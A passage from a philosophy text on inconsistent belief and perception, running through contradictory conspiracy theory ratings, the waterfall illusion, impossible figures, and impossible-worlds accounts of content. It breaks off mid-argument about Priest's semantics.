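
Before these experiments, the most striking evidence for inconsistent beliefs came from research on conspiracy theories. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with various theories about the death of Princess Diana. Students who gave higher ratings to the theory that she faked her death also tended to give higher ratings to the theory that business enemies of her companion's family killed her. The correlation was .25, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect positive correlation.

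In a second study, 102 students rated two theories about Osama bin Laden, that he was still alive and that he was already dead when American forces raided his compound in 2011. The ratings were again positively correlated (.21), and Wood and colleagues concluded that believing bin Laden is alive apparently doesn't stop people from believing that he has been dead for years. Both ratings also correlated positively with the belief that the American government was hiding something about the raid, and after they controlled for this belief, the two ratings were no longer correlated. The researchers proposed that people who distrust the authorities will give some credit to almost any account that contradicts the official one, even when the accounts contradict each other.

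Other researchers replicated the correlation many times, and it became a standard illustration of how irrational conspiracy theorists are. But a correlation does not show how many people believe either theory. In the study about Diana, the theory that she faked her death received an average rating of 1.52 out of 7, so nearly everyone rejected it. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, complained that two of the study's three authors had since come to see problems with the idea of a self-supporting conspiracist worldview but had not acknowledged the problem with their own study.

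To see what can go wrong, suppose a hundred people rate two theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as the midpoint.

| What they think happened to Diana | People | "Secret agents killed her" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly an accident | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Probably an accident | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Secret agents killed her | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| She faked her death | 10 | 2 | 4 |

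Nobody here agrees with both theories, yet the correlation between the two columns is about .51. The average rating for each theory is 1.7, so the fifty people who are certain it was an accident are below average on both. The thirty who think it probably was an accident are above average on both, even though their rating of 2 means "disagree". Among these eighty people, who all reject both theories, the correlation is 1, and including the twenty conspiracy theorists lowers it to about .51. Among those twenty alone, the correlation is −1, because whoever accepts one theory rejects the other.

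Much the same thing seems to have happened in the real data. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, ran four studies with 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, covering 28 pairs of conspiracy theories. They also asked participants whether they believed the official story of each event. As in the earlier work, the overall correlation was positive for every pair, and it averaged .40. It was .43 among people who believed the official story and −.13 among people who disbelieved it, who are the only ones likely to believe two conspiracy theories about the same event. In this second group, the correlation was −.25 when one theory implied that a person was dead and the other implied that the person was alive.

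The averages hide some variation. In the large Dutch study, among people who rejected the official account of climate change, thinking that the climate is changing for natural reasons correlated positively (.33) with thinking that it is not changing at all. Some of the pairs are also less contradictory than they look. Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that a drug company could hide a cure for one cancer and obstruct research into another. *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, a Serbian study, addresses this problem by separating theories that necessarily exclude each other from theories that only probably do, and by using interviews as well as ratings. In all four of van Prooijen's studies, a few people did endorse both theories in a pair, but the studies undermine the claim that believing one makes a person more likely to believe the other.

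Someone who gives high ratings to both theories may not believe both. In the bin Laden study, the measure of endorsement combined agreement with ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory was. A detective can find it plausible that the butler committed the crime alone, and also plausible that the gardener did, while knowing that both can't be true. Some people may also endorse a conspiracy theory to show what they think of the government, so the problem of insincerity arises here too.

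In *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*, Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky try to improve on correlations by testing whether each person's answers could be a coherent person's degrees of belief. If two theories cannot both be true, their probabilities must not add up to more than 1, so a person who gives .7 to one and .5 to the other is incoherent. The nearest coherent answers are .6 and .4, and the person's distance from them, about .14, measures the incoherence. Cruz and colleagues applied measures of this kind to eight studies with 8,590 participants and again found more incoherence among people who believed conspiracy theories. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a preprint on the same data, reports that about 40% of people high in conspiracism were incoherent about at least one pair of theories.

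This is better evidence, because rejecting both theories cannot produce it. Someone who gives both a probability near 0 is coherent. But for the same reason, people who reject conspiracy theories have much less opportunity to break the rule than people who take many of them seriously, so some association was to be expected. The method also treats ratings as probabilities. If someone ticks "somewhat agree" for both theories and means only that he wouldn't rule out either, he has not assigned them probabilities that add up to more than 1.

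### What people think they see

The conspiracy studies concern events that most participants know only from the news, but people may be no more consistent about seeing, which everyone has experienced. Philosophers distinguish two conceptions of vision. Indirect Realists think that seeing involves awareness of mental images that represent physical objects, and Direct Realists think it does not (Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt 2026, *Direct or Indirect Realism?*). According to a Direct Realist, when you look at an apple, you see the apple and no picture of it in your mind.

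Many philosophers have assumed that laypeople are Direct Realists. To test this, Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023), in *Fragmented and conflicted*, asked laypeople to rate their agreement with statements and pictures expressing either Direct Realism or a competing conception. Many agreed with both, and consistent Direct Realists were the exception. Fischer et al. (2025) describe laypeople as almost evenly split between the two conceptions, with many "torn souls" who feel compelled to endorse both.

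The survey is good evidence that people do not share one common-sense view of vision. It is weaker evidence that any one person has inconsistent beliefs about vision, because "see" can be used in different senses. We can say that we saw the Prime Minister last night and also that we saw only a television screen. Similarly, a participant might agree that she sees the apple and that she sees an image of it, if by the second she means that her brain produces the image by which she sees the apple. A picture of an image inside someone's head is even more open to interpretation than a sentence. To check whether a participant's two answers conflict, researchers could show her both together and ask whether she would withdraw one or explain how both could be right, as Sommer and Lombrozo did with the whales and the ducks.

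### Both near and not near

All the evidence so far concerns conflicts between separate beliefs. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) asked people whether they agreed with contradictions stated in a single sentence, and many did. He showed 149 American undergraduates seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. The circle was as far from the square as the screen allowed in Pair A, moved closer with each pair, and touched the square in Pair G. "Near" is vague, so somewhere in the middle there are borderline cases, in which the circle is neither clearly near the square nor clearly not near it.

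Each student rated the same sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Some rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", or the shorter "The circle both is and isn't near the square". Others rated a version with "neither ... nor". That version is also a contradiction, because denying that the circle is near the square implies that it isn't near, and denying that it isn't near implies that it is.

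In all four versions, students on average agreed most with these sentences for pairs in the middle of the range. The highest average was only 4.1, for Pair C, because students disagreed about which pair was the best example. A student's highest rating was most often 7, meaning full agreement, and most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. Just over half (76) gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as we would expect from someone who thought a contradiction could never be even slightly true. Ripley suspects that the 40 whose ratings only rose or only fell were ignoring half of the sentence.

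The students could see the circles, so they were not guessing, and they had no reason to be insincere. But they may have changed their reading of "near" mid-sentence, agreeing that the circle was near by one standard and not near by another. Ripley uses the shorter sentences to argue against one form of this explanation, on which "near the square" can change its meaning from use to use, as "you" does. If I say "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you", I can mean a different person each time. If I say "Mona sees you, and Louie does too", they must both see the same person, because I use "you" only once. "The circle both is and isn't near the square" also uses "near the square" only once, so the phrase can't change its meaning partway through, yet students agreed with this sentence too. The argument does not affect theories on which the phrase keeps its meaning and only the range of things it applies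 to shifts. Ripley thinks the two best explanations of the results are that the students were not really agreeing with a contradiction, or that they were and the contradiction was true.

What the students believed matters more here. Someone who says that a circle both is and isn't near a square may be representing it as being two incompatible ways at once, or he may only mean that it is a borderline case. The second belief is consistent, and "it is and it isn't" is an ordinary way to express it. If he believed the contradiction, we would expect him to accept each half on its own, for example by agreeing with the sentence "The circle is near the square" about Pair C. Ripley's experiment cannot show whether he would, because each student rated only one sentence.

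## Describing and explaining experiences of the impossible

Ripley's students may have meant only that the circle was a borderline case. Reports of the waterfall illusion are harder to explain away. If you stare at a waterfall for a while and then look at a rock beside it, the rock seems to drift upwards and also to stay where it is. You can get the same effect by watching a spiral spin on a record turntable and then switching the turntable off. The psychologist John Frisby wrote in 1979, "What we see is logically impossible!" In *The Waterfall Illusion*, Crane (1988) agreed with Frisby about what we see, and used the illusion to argue that perceptions have a different kind of content from beliefs.

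### Crane's argument

Many philosophers think that the content of a belief consists of concepts, so that nobody can believe that a rock is moving without having the concept of motion. *Conceptualists* say the same about perception. Crane argued against them by adapting Frege's test. Conceptualists, he thought, should accept a perceptual version of it: if someone can see a thing as F and at the same time see it as not G, then F and G are different perceptual concepts. The argument then goes as follows:

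1. The rock looks as if it is moving and, at the same time, as if it is not moving.
2. If perceptual content consists of concepts, the perceptual version of the test applies to it.
3. By that test, the concept in the first half of the content must be different from the concept in the second half.
4. But both halves involve the same concept, *moving*, which would therefore have to be different from itself.
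5. So perceptual content does not consist of concepts.

Crane contrasts the waterfall illusion with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines believes that they are equal but still sees them as unequal. Her belief conflicts with her experience, but the content of each could be true. In the waterfall illusion, according to Crane, the conflict is within the content of a single attitude. This conflict does not depend on what the viewer believes, and Crane doubts that anyone would judge the rock to be moving. A viewer might sooner judge that she was drunk. If Crane is right, the waterfall illusion is a case of single-state inconsistency, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion.

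Crane follows the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought that illusions were especially useful for discovering how normal perception works. Crane compares them to diseases, which doctors study partly to understand healthy bodies. This seems reasonable even for a rare illusion, since we presumably see the rock with the same visual system before and after looking at the water.

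### Whether the argument reaches its conclusion

D. H. Mellor replied in the same issue of the journal that the experience must contain the concept of motion, because otherwise its two halves could not conflict. In *Concepts in Perception* (1988), Crane answers that a thermometer can indicate that the temperature is 70 degrees without having the concept of a degree. In his view, the visual system carries information in much the same way, and the viewer needs concepts only to form a belief. This answers Mellor, because a faulty thermometer with two displays could show 70 on one and 60 on the other, and the readings would conflict although the thermometer has no concepts.

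The second premise is weaker. Frege's test assumes a rational thinker, but Crane himself suggests that perception may be "sub-rational", since what we know does not change how the rock looks. If so, a conceptualist can say that the test is not suitable for perception. David Hamlyn argued roughly this in 1994, saying that nothing about a concept prevents a thing from looking as if the concept both does and does not apply to it. Jeff Speaks has added that rational people have conflicting desires, and nobody concludes from this that desires contain no concepts.

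Serrano (2020), in *Conceptualism and Contradictory Experiences*, defends conceptualism but thinks Hamlyn concedes too much. Conceptualists want the content of an experience to be something we can go on to believe. If we counted contents one way for experiences and another way for beliefs, it would be hard to say that an experience and a belief ever had the same content. Oguchi (小口, 2014), in *知覚は矛盾を許容するか?* ("Does perception permit contradiction?"), answers Speaks by pointing out that a perception, like a belief and unlike a desire, is supposed to fit the world. Both points show that perception resembles belief in some ways, but not that reason governs perception, which is what the test requires. So Crane's conclusion about concepts does not seem to follow even if his first premise is true. The first premise matters more for anyone who has to say what the viewer's experience represents.

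### One experience or two

Perhaps the rock never looks both moving and still at the same time. Its appearance might instead switch between the two too quickly for us to notice, much as a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, seems to flip between two orientations. Crane considered this and called it "unduly stipulative", given how the illusion looks. York Gunther defended a version of it in 2001. He argued that nobody has a way of counting experiences that would justify insisting there is only one, and that we could instead assign motion and rest to two partly independent visual faculties. He also doubted that a literal contradiction could give anyone a reason to believe anything, as experiences are supposed to do.

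Serrano points out that people can choose how to see a Necker cube by looking at a different face of it, and that one orientation disappears when the other appears. Neither is true of the rock, so the comparison is a good objection to rapid flipping. He also argues, less convincingly, that if we posit separate faculties for motion and rest, we might as well posit one for each of the colours in a reddish-yellow book. There is independent evidence that we process motion and position separately, and we need no such faculties to explain the colour of a book.

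Mellor proposed that the viewer has two inclinations, one to believe that the rock is moving and one to believe that it is not, and that one overrides the other. Crane replied that it would normally be irrational to remain inclined to believe something despite conclusive evidence against it. Yet the rock still looks as if it is moving after we have checked that it is not. This is a good reason to distinguish how something looks from what we are inclined to believe, but it does not show that there is only one experience, since two separate experiences could equally persist despite the evidence.

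Barry left this problem open when he relied on an intuitive notion of a composite state. The best reason for counting one experience here is that the viewer sees one rock as having both features. She doesn't have to compare what she sees now with what she saw a moment ago.

### Two kinds of motion

Other critics accept that there is one experience but deny that it is contradictory, because the rock seems to have one property and to lack a different one. Crane anticipated this kind of reply, on which the rock might look in some sense "intrinsically moving" and also look as if it is not moving relative to other objects. He objected that this could not be right for the spiral, because its position relative to other objects makes no difference to the illusion.

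Mellor suggested a better pair of concepts, *moving* and *having moved*. A thing is moving if it is in motion at an instant, and it has moved if it is in different places at different times. We can see that the hour hand of a clock has moved without seeing it moving. We can also notice something because it is moving, before we see that it has changed place. Mellor thought we have a separate perceptual mechanism for each, and that in the waterfall illusion the two mechanisms give conflicting results. Crane found the suggestion of two mechanisms plausible.

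Serrano prefers to distinguish contortion from displacement. The edges and surfaces of the rock seem to ripple, swell and shrink, but the rock does not seem to leave its place, just as a man shivering on the spot is moving in one sense and still in another. One might object that a surface cannot ripple unless parts of it change position. Serrano replies that someone can believe without contradiction that a kettle is hot and standing still, even though heat is the motion of particles. We should describe what people see using their own concepts rather than what physics implies.

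That is a good reply, but rippling seems to be the wrong description. Serrano himself cites a researcher who says that the rocks seem to move *upwards* without reaching a new position. Swelling and shrinking would have no overall direction, but the illusory motion is always opposite to the water's. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis describe the illusion much as Serrano does, and Oguchi complains that they support their description only with their own impressions.

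Oguchi also discusses an experiment by Nishida and Johnston (1999) that tested whether position really looks unchanged. Participants kept their eyes on a fixed point while a windmill pattern turned on one side of it. A stationary windmill then replaced the turning one for 2.2 seconds and seemed to rotate backwards. Meanwhile, a second windmill appeared for 0.2 seconds on the other side, where there had been no rotation, so that the researchers could compare the apparent tilt of the two. The first windmill looked tilted in the direction of its illusory rotation, but by less than its apparent speed implied. So the rock probably doesn't look perfectly still either, but how far it seems to have gone still doesn't match how fast it seems to be moving.

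Oguchi nevertheless denies that the experience is contradictory. The brain processes motion and position in separate "maps", and information in one map implies nothing about information in the other. He therefore thinks we should say that the rock looks as if it is moving and not changing position, which becomes a contradiction only when we add the belief that whatever moves changes position.

To see whether this is right, suppose that the rock looks as if it is rising at a steady 1 centimetre per second, that this goes on for 10 seconds, and that at the end the rock looks no higher than it did at the start. Let *h*(*t*) be its height after *t* seconds. The apparent motion requires that

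*h*(10) − *h*(0) = 1 × 10 = 10 centimetres,

while the apparent position requires that *h*(10) − *h*(0) = 0. No rock could meet both requirements, whatever the viewer believes about motion. At a single instant there would be no conflict, but as Mellor says, anything that moves for a finite time has moved, and this illusion can last for tens of seconds.

Mellor and Oguchi therefore have a good answer to Crane. His argument works only if one concept appears twice, and "moving upwards but no higher" contains two different concepts. But they have not shown that the rock could be the way it looks. If the viewer has a single experience of the rock over those seconds, the content of that experience is still contradictory, because things could not be that way.

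### Pictures of impossible objects

Impossible figures show more clearly how a content can be impossible without having the form "F and not F". The best known is the tri-bar, a drawing of three straight bars that seem to meet at right angles and form a closed triangle. The Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew a version in 1934. Macpherson (2010), in *Impossible Figures*, explains why the figure is impossible by comparing how far away its corners look. Corner *c* looks further away than corner *a*, and *a* looks further away than *b*, but *b* looks exactly as far away as *c*, so *c* would have to be further away than itself.

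The structure is easier to see with three small tiles, each facing the viewer and each at a single distance. Suppose a picture shows A in front of B, B in front of C, and C in front of A. Any two of these claims can be true together, as the table shows.

| Claims we keep | Distances that make them true | Claim that is then false |
|---|---|---|
| A is in front of B; B is in front of C | A at 1 m, B at 2 m, C at 3 m | C is in front of A |
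| B is in front of C; C is in front of A | B at 1 m, C at 2 m, A at 3 m | A is in front of B |
| C is in front of A; A is in front of B | C at 1 m, A at 2 m, B at 3 m | B is in front of C |

If all three were true, A would be nearer than B, B nearer than C, and C nearer than A, so A would be nearer than itself. This contradiction depends on each tile having only one distance. You can close a cardboard box by tucking each flap over the next, all the way round, because each flap is higher at one end than at the other. Before calling a picture impossible, we should check that it does not show something like the box.

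The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a mathematician, drew a staircase in which each step is lower than the one before and the last leads back to the first. In *Impossible Objects* (1958), they noted that "each part of the structure is acceptable as representing a flight of steps". Macpherson suggests that every picture of an impossible object shows parts that are each possible, and that only their combination is impossible. Nobody can draw a round square, because every part of its outline would have to be both straight and curved. So Spinoza may have been right that we cannot imagine a square circle, but it does not follow that we cannot see anything as impossible.

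He might have answered that we see a list of possible parts with nothing to connect them. Some evidence supports this in certain cases. Macpherson reports that adults see at once that a four-cornered version of the tri-bar is impossible when its corners are close together, but take longer when they are far apart. This suggests that when the corners are far apart, people have to look from one to the next and put together what they find. A viewer of a large figure may therefore have a series of consistent experiences and then judge that they do not fit together, whereas it is more natural to say that a viewer of a small figure sees all the corners at once, and sees them as joined.

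The logician Chris Mortensen has argued that we need inconsistent theories to describe what people see in pictures of impossible objects. Dodik's *Modeling Human Vision with Differential Geometry* offers a consistent description, representing these objects on a computer as shapes that have a local geometry but cannot be assembled as a whole in three dimensions. Mortensen's objection to consistent descriptions in general is that they leave out the content of the experience. Someone who looks at the tri-bar sees three bars that all meet, so a full description of how things look to her has to include all three joints, although they could not exist together. This seems right about the content, but it is no objection to using consistent mathematics to explain how the picture works.

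### How a consistent mechanism produces inconsistent content

Someone can see an impossible motion without anything impossible happening in the brain. On the standard explanation, which Oguchi takes from the vision scientist Stuart Anstis and his colleagues, different cells respond to different directions of motion. When we look at a still scene, the "up" cells and the "down" cells might both fire 10 times a second, so they cancel out and we see no motion. If we look at falling water and then at a still rock, the "down" cells are less active than usual, firing perhaps 6 times a second. The "up" cells still fire 10 times a second, so the rock seems to rise. Other cells, which respond to position, are unaffected and signal that the rock is where it was. Each group of cells is in a possible state, but what the two states represent together is impossible.

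People with a rare kind of brain damage can see where things are but cannot see them move, which is further evidence that the brain processes position and motion separately. Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, review many experiments on people without brain damage and conclude that inconsistent perception is common.

In one experiment, participants watched a target move across a moving background. The background changed how fast the target seemed to go, but it had less effect than it should have on where participants indicated the target was after half a second. For example, if a background makes a target look 4 centimetres per second faster, the target should look 2 centimetres further along after half a second. The mismatch was even greater in a later experiment, where a background moving to the left made the target seem to move to the right, yet participants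 saw it end up too far to the left.

The second case is a display called the double-drift illusion. A blurred, striped patch travels across the screen while its stripes slide in another direction. If the viewer looks slightly to one side, a patch travelling diagonally can seem to move straight up or down. Smeets and Brenner added a vertical red line. The patch then seems to move parallel to the line, but it also seems to be on the left of the line in the upper half of the display and on the right in the lower half. These can't both be true, because something moving parallel to a straight line can't cross it.

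A third experiment concerns flashes that appear just as people move their eyes. People tend to see such flashes too close to where they are looking, and some researchers explained this as a brief compression of all of visual space. Smeets, Brenner and their colleagues tested this explanation by showing the flashes on a background of red and green areas. If the whole scene were compressed, the background would shift with the flash, and participants would still see the flash against the right colour. Instead, they saw flashes that had appeared on green as being on red.

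These results complicate Crane's contrast with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Smeets and Brenner point out that the fins change how long the lines look without changing where their ends seem to be. In their version, three red marks look evenly spaced, and the ends of two line segments look level with the marks, yet one segment looks longer than the other. So the illusion involves a conflict within perception as well as one between perception and belief.

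Some of their examples are better than others. They begin with a picture of a checkerboard in which two squares printed in the same grey look different because one seems to be in shadow. As they acknowledge, the judgement that the squares match is about the grey on the page, and the judgement that they differ is about the paint on the depicted board, so both can be correct. In another experiment, participants used each hand to move an unseen finger to where it felt level with a visible target. When both fingers were in those positions, they generally did not feel level with each other. These judgements do disagree, but participants made them in different tasks, so the disagreement need not mean that anyone had a single impossible experience. The waterfall illusion and the double-drift display are better evidence of such an experience, because viewers see the conflict in one object as they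 watch it.

The result of a spatial judgement can depend on the order in which people make its steps, which a consistent visual space with an unusual geometry cannot explain. In *Why We Don't Mind to Be Inconsistent*, Smeets and Brenner gave people a sheet with four dots at the corners of a square, joined in pairs by two horizontal lines with arrow fins, and asked them to find the centre. People did this once by halving the horizontal distances first, and once by halving the vertical distances first. If visual space were only stretched or slanted, both methods would lead to the same point, but the two points differed systematically.

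### Separate answers to separate questions

Smeets and Brenner propose that we use our senses to answer particular questions, such as how fast something is moving or where it is, rather than to build a single model of the world. For each question, we use the information best suited to it. Since the best information differs between questions, the answers may be inconsistent.

They also explain why making the answers agree would not help. To judge where something is in relation to ourselves, we need to know which way our eyes and head are pointing. We know this only roughly, so these judgements are accurate to about half a degree. We can detect much smaller movements by comparing nearby parts of the image in the eye, without knowing which way the eye is pointing. If we adjusted our estimate of motion to agree with our estimate of position, the motion estimate would become less accurate. An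 animal running from a predator needs to know quickly where the predator is and how fast it is coming, but it does not matter much if the two estimates disagree slightly.

This explains why our estimates conflict, but it does not fully explain the experience of the waterfall. Smeets and Brenner say that we rarely notice inconsistencies because we ask only one question at a time, and they admit that they can't explain why the world still seems coherent to us. If we got only one answer at a time, all these cases would be examples of multi-state inconsistency. But the viewer of the rock seems to have both answers at once. Oguchi's account partly explains this experience. He follows a theory on which attention takes features from separate maps and assigns them to one object, so that we see a single rock that is both rising and staying in the same place.

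### The problem for Bayesian theories

Many scientists think of perception as a way of working out what most probably caused the image in the eye. They often use Bayes's rule, according to which

P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image).

Here P(scene) is the probability of the scene before we take the image into account, and P(scene | image) is its probability afterwards. An impossible scene starts with a probability of zero and stays there, however well it would match the image. Any possible scene that could have produced the image is more probable, even a very strange one. So if we always saw the most probable scene, we would never see an impossible one.

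Smeets and Brenner consider two replies. The first is that pictures can show fantasies, so it is not so improbable that one would show something impossible. This reply does not work for objects that we see directly. The psychologist Richard Gregory made a wooden object with a gap in it that looks like a complete tri-bar from one angle, and a large sculpture in East Perth, Australia, does the same. The second reply is that the rule does not apply, because no real object could produce the image. This is mistaken. Andrew Lipson built a LEGO model that looks like M. C. Escher's endless staircase when photographed from the right place, and people who see the photograph still see the impossible staircase. Macpherson reports that psychologists commonly explain these experiences by saying that the visual system follows fairly rigid rules. One rule is that things with no visible gap between them are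 joined, and we go on seeing them as joined even when this produces an impossible object.

But this is a problem only for theories on which we see the most probable *whole* scene. Smeets and Brenner accept that we might use Bayesian methods to answer questions about the parts, and a simple example shows how this could lead to an impossible whole. Suppose that a tri-bar must have a gap at one of its three corners, and that the gap is equally likely to be at each. Then the probability that the bars meet at any given corner is 2/3. If we take the more probable answer for each corner separately, we will conclude that the bars meet at all three, which has a probability of 0. The probabilities are coherent, but we reach an impossible object because we settle each question separately and then combine the answers.

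### Describing what people say they see

Aaron Sloman has used impossible figures to argue against the idea that seeing a scene involves building a model of it in the head. Nobody could build a complete model of the tri-bar, but a system could easily store many separate pieces of information about its parts. This is close to what Smeets and Brenner say, though Sloman starts by asking how one could design a working mind.

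Daniel Dennett's method is useful for describing the content before we try to explain it. He recommends treating people's reports of their experience as we treat fiction. A reader can say what happens in the Sherlock Holmes stories without believing any of it, and can also say that the stories contradict each other, since Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one and in his leg in another. In the same way, a psychologist can record that, according to the viewer, the rock rises and stays where it is, and then look for the cause in the viewer's brain. The psychologist need not believe that any rock could do this, or that anything in the brain both moves and stays still.

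With this method, we still have to interpret what people say. Conan Doyle probably just forgot what he had written about Watson's wound, and he never described a wound in both places at once. Similarly, someone who says that the rock "moves and doesn't move" may be speaking loosely, as Ripley's students may have been. We could ask her whether the rock is getting any closer to the branch above it. If she says that it only shimmers, Serrano is right about her experience, which is consistent. But if she says that it has been rising steadily and is no closer to the branch than before, she is describing something that could not happen.

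## Choosing a formal account of content that can include contradictions

We need a general account of what contents are in order to compare the content of the waterfall illusion with other contents, or to work out what else a person with such a content would believe. The best-known formal account, which uses possible worlds, cannot describe what the viewer of the rock sees.

### Contents as sets of possible worlds

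Lewis described possible worlds that would fit Pierre's beliefs. We can also use possible worlds to say what contents are. Suppose we care about only two questions: whether it is raining (p) and whether Dr Shah is in the office (q). If we ignore all other differences between worlds, there are four:

| World | Is it raining? | Is Dr Shah in? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes |
| w2 | Yes | No |
| w3 | No | Yes |
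| w4 | No | No |

The content of a sentence is the set of worlds where it is true. "It is raining" has the content {w1, w2}, and "it is not raining" has the content {w3, w4}. The content of "p and q" is the set of worlds that the contents of p and q share. For example, if p has the content {w1, w2} and q has the content {w1, w3}, then "p and q" has the content {w1}.

We can model Mara's beliefs in the same way, as the set S of worlds that, for all she believes, could be the actual one. She believes a content X if X is true at every world in S, that is, if S ⊆ X. If she sees rain through the window but has no idea whether Dr Shah is in, S is {w1, w2}. When she hears that Dr Shah is in, she rules out w2, and S shrinks to {w1}.

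Contradictions are a problem for this account. The sets {w1, w2} and {w3, w4} share no worlds, so the content of "p and not-p" is the empty set. The content of "q and not-q" is also the empty set, so a contradiction about the weather has the same content as one about Dr Shah. Every other claim that could not be true has this content too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) gives as examples the claims that swans are blue and not blue, and that Charles is a married bachelor.

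If Mara believed that it was both raining and not raining, S would have to be included in the empty set, so S would be empty. The empty set is included in every set, so Mara would also believe that Dr Shah is in, that Dr Shah is away, and anything else we can express.

The same thing happens if she has two separate beliefs, p and not-p, instead of a single contradictory one. S must then be included in both {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, so it must be empty. The model therefore does not distinguish single-state from multi-state inconsistency. It also implies that anyone who was inconsistent about whales in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiments believed everything, including that whales are fish.

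### Logical omniscience

The model also gives consistent people too many beliefs. If S is included in X, and X is included in Y, then S is included in Y. So Mara believes everything that follows from what she believes, however long the proof. She also believes every necessary truth, because a necessary truth is true at every world. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it, but the model implies that everyone, including people looking for a counterexample, already believed it.

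Robert Stalnaker, who defended possible worlds in *Inquiry* (1984), replied that ignorance of a necessary truth is ignorance about sentences. Suppose a student is unsure whether 17 × 13 = 221. On Stalnaker's view there is only one necessary proposition, and the student believes it, but he doesn't know that "17 × 13 = 221" expresses it. He has not ruled out possible worlds where people use these numerals differently and the sentence is false, so we can describe his ignorance without impossible worlds.

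This works well for a student who has misunderstood a symbol. But another student might know what each numeral means and what "×" and "=" mean. Those facts together imply that the sentence is true, so if he believes everything that follows from his beliefs, he must believe it is true. Stalnaker therefore also divided a person's beliefs into separate consistent sets, so that the student might know all the rules without putting them together.

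We can treat apparent belief in a contradiction similarly. When Frege published his inconsistent system, he believed only that certain sentences expressed truths. There are possible worlds where they do, so he did not believe anything impossible. This resembles Lewis's treatment of Pierre. But the approach does not help with experiences of the rock or the tri-bar, because those are not about sentences, and a viewer who speaks no language could presumably have them.

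### Adding an impossible world

The alternative is to add ways things could not be. Let w5 be a world where it is both raining and not raining, and Dr Shah is in. We can no longer assume that "not-p" is true exactly where "p" is not true, so we have to state separately which sentences are true at w5.

| World | p | not-p | p and not-p | q | not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | True | | | True | |
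| w2 | True | | | | True |
| w3 | | True | | True | |
| w4 | | True | | | True |
| w5 | True | True | True | True | |

The content of "p and not-p" is now {w5}, while the content of "q and not-q" is still the empty set, so the two contradictions differ in content. If S is {w5}, Mara believes that it is raining, that it is not raining, that it is both raining and not raining, and that Dr Shah is in. But she does not believe that Dr Shah is away, because "not-q" is not true at w5, so she has a contradictory belief without believing everything.

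To give "q and not-q" a content of its own, we need a second extra world where it is true. Anyone whose only world is w5 believes "p and not-p" as well as each half. To describe someone who believes each half but not their conjunction, we can add w6, where "p" and "not-p" are both true but "p and not-p" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worlds like w6 are useful for modelling a database that draws on several sources, such as witnesses who contradict each other at a trial. We may want to record what each witness said without recording that anyone asserted both things.

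Sometimes, though, we need to keep the contradiction whole. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is a novel in which a Mad Mathematician produces a round square in chapter one and mathematicians everywhere are amazed in chapter two. If we split the story into consistent parts, one with a round object and another with a square one, we cannot explain why the mathematicians are amazed. The same goes for the tri-bar, as Mortensen argued.

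We can take w5 to be no more than a list of sentences, so talk of impossible worlds need not commit us to places where it both rains and does not. Such a commitment would be a real difficulty for anyone who thinks, as Lewis did, that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Jago (2013), in *Impossible Worlds*, calls impossible worlds representations of impossible things and happenings, and a representation of a round square need not be round or square. Jago disagrees here with Graham Priest, who holds that any of the usual accounts of what possible worlds are can also be given for impossible ones.

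An impossible world need not contain a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers define an impossible world as any way things could not have been. If Leonardo necessarily painted the Mona Lisa, then a world where someone else painted it is impossible by this definition, even though it breaks no law of logic. Other philosophers count only worlds that break a law of logic. Impossible worlds have a precedent in Saul Kripke's work on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. *Mission Impossible* (2024) explains that Kripke introduced "non-normal" worlds, where some logical words behave differently, but did not describe them as impossible.

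### Priest on thinking about what could not exist

Priest developed the most ambitious account of this kind in *Towards Non-Being* (2005). It covers both the things people think about and the contents of their thoughts. In a review, Beall describes the book as a development of Richard Routley's "noneism". Routley held that some objects do not exist and, unlike Alexius Meinong, did not give them a lesser kind of being.

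A noneist wants to say that an object has whatever properties we characterise it as having. Holmes is a detective because Conan Doyle wrote him as one, and a square circle is square and circular. But without some restriction, this principle would let us prove anything. Suppose I characterise Max as a thing that is identical to itself and such that the moon is made of cheese. If Max has the properties I gave him, the moon is made of cheese.

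Other defenders of non-existent objects tried to limit which properties we can use to describe them. Priest allows any properties, but holds that the object has them at the worlds that match our representation of it, which may not include the actual world. Holmes is a detective in the worlds of the stories. The square circle is square and circular at certain impossible worlds, and in ours it is just something people think about. Suárez, who called it a being of reason, might have liked this view. Priest's account gives a consistent way to describe such an object, but it doesn't resolve Spinoza's doubt that anyone has a single thought about one.

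Priest uses three kinds of world. The laws of logic hold at possible worlds, and some of them are different at impossible worlds. At open worlds, the truth of one sentence doesn't constrain the truth of any other, so "p and q" can be true where "p" is not. A person believes whatever is true at all the worlds that fit their beliefs. Since some of these worlds may be open, a person can believe one thing without believing anything else that follows from it.

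For the second edition, which Kow, in a review of *Towards Non-Being*, discusses, Priest added a part on impossible worlds. He requires that for any two different sentences, there is a world where the first is true and the second is not. We can see why from a pair of logically equivalent sentences:

- Holmes lived in Baker Street.
- Either Holmes lived in Baker Street and E = mc², or Holmes lived in Baker Street.

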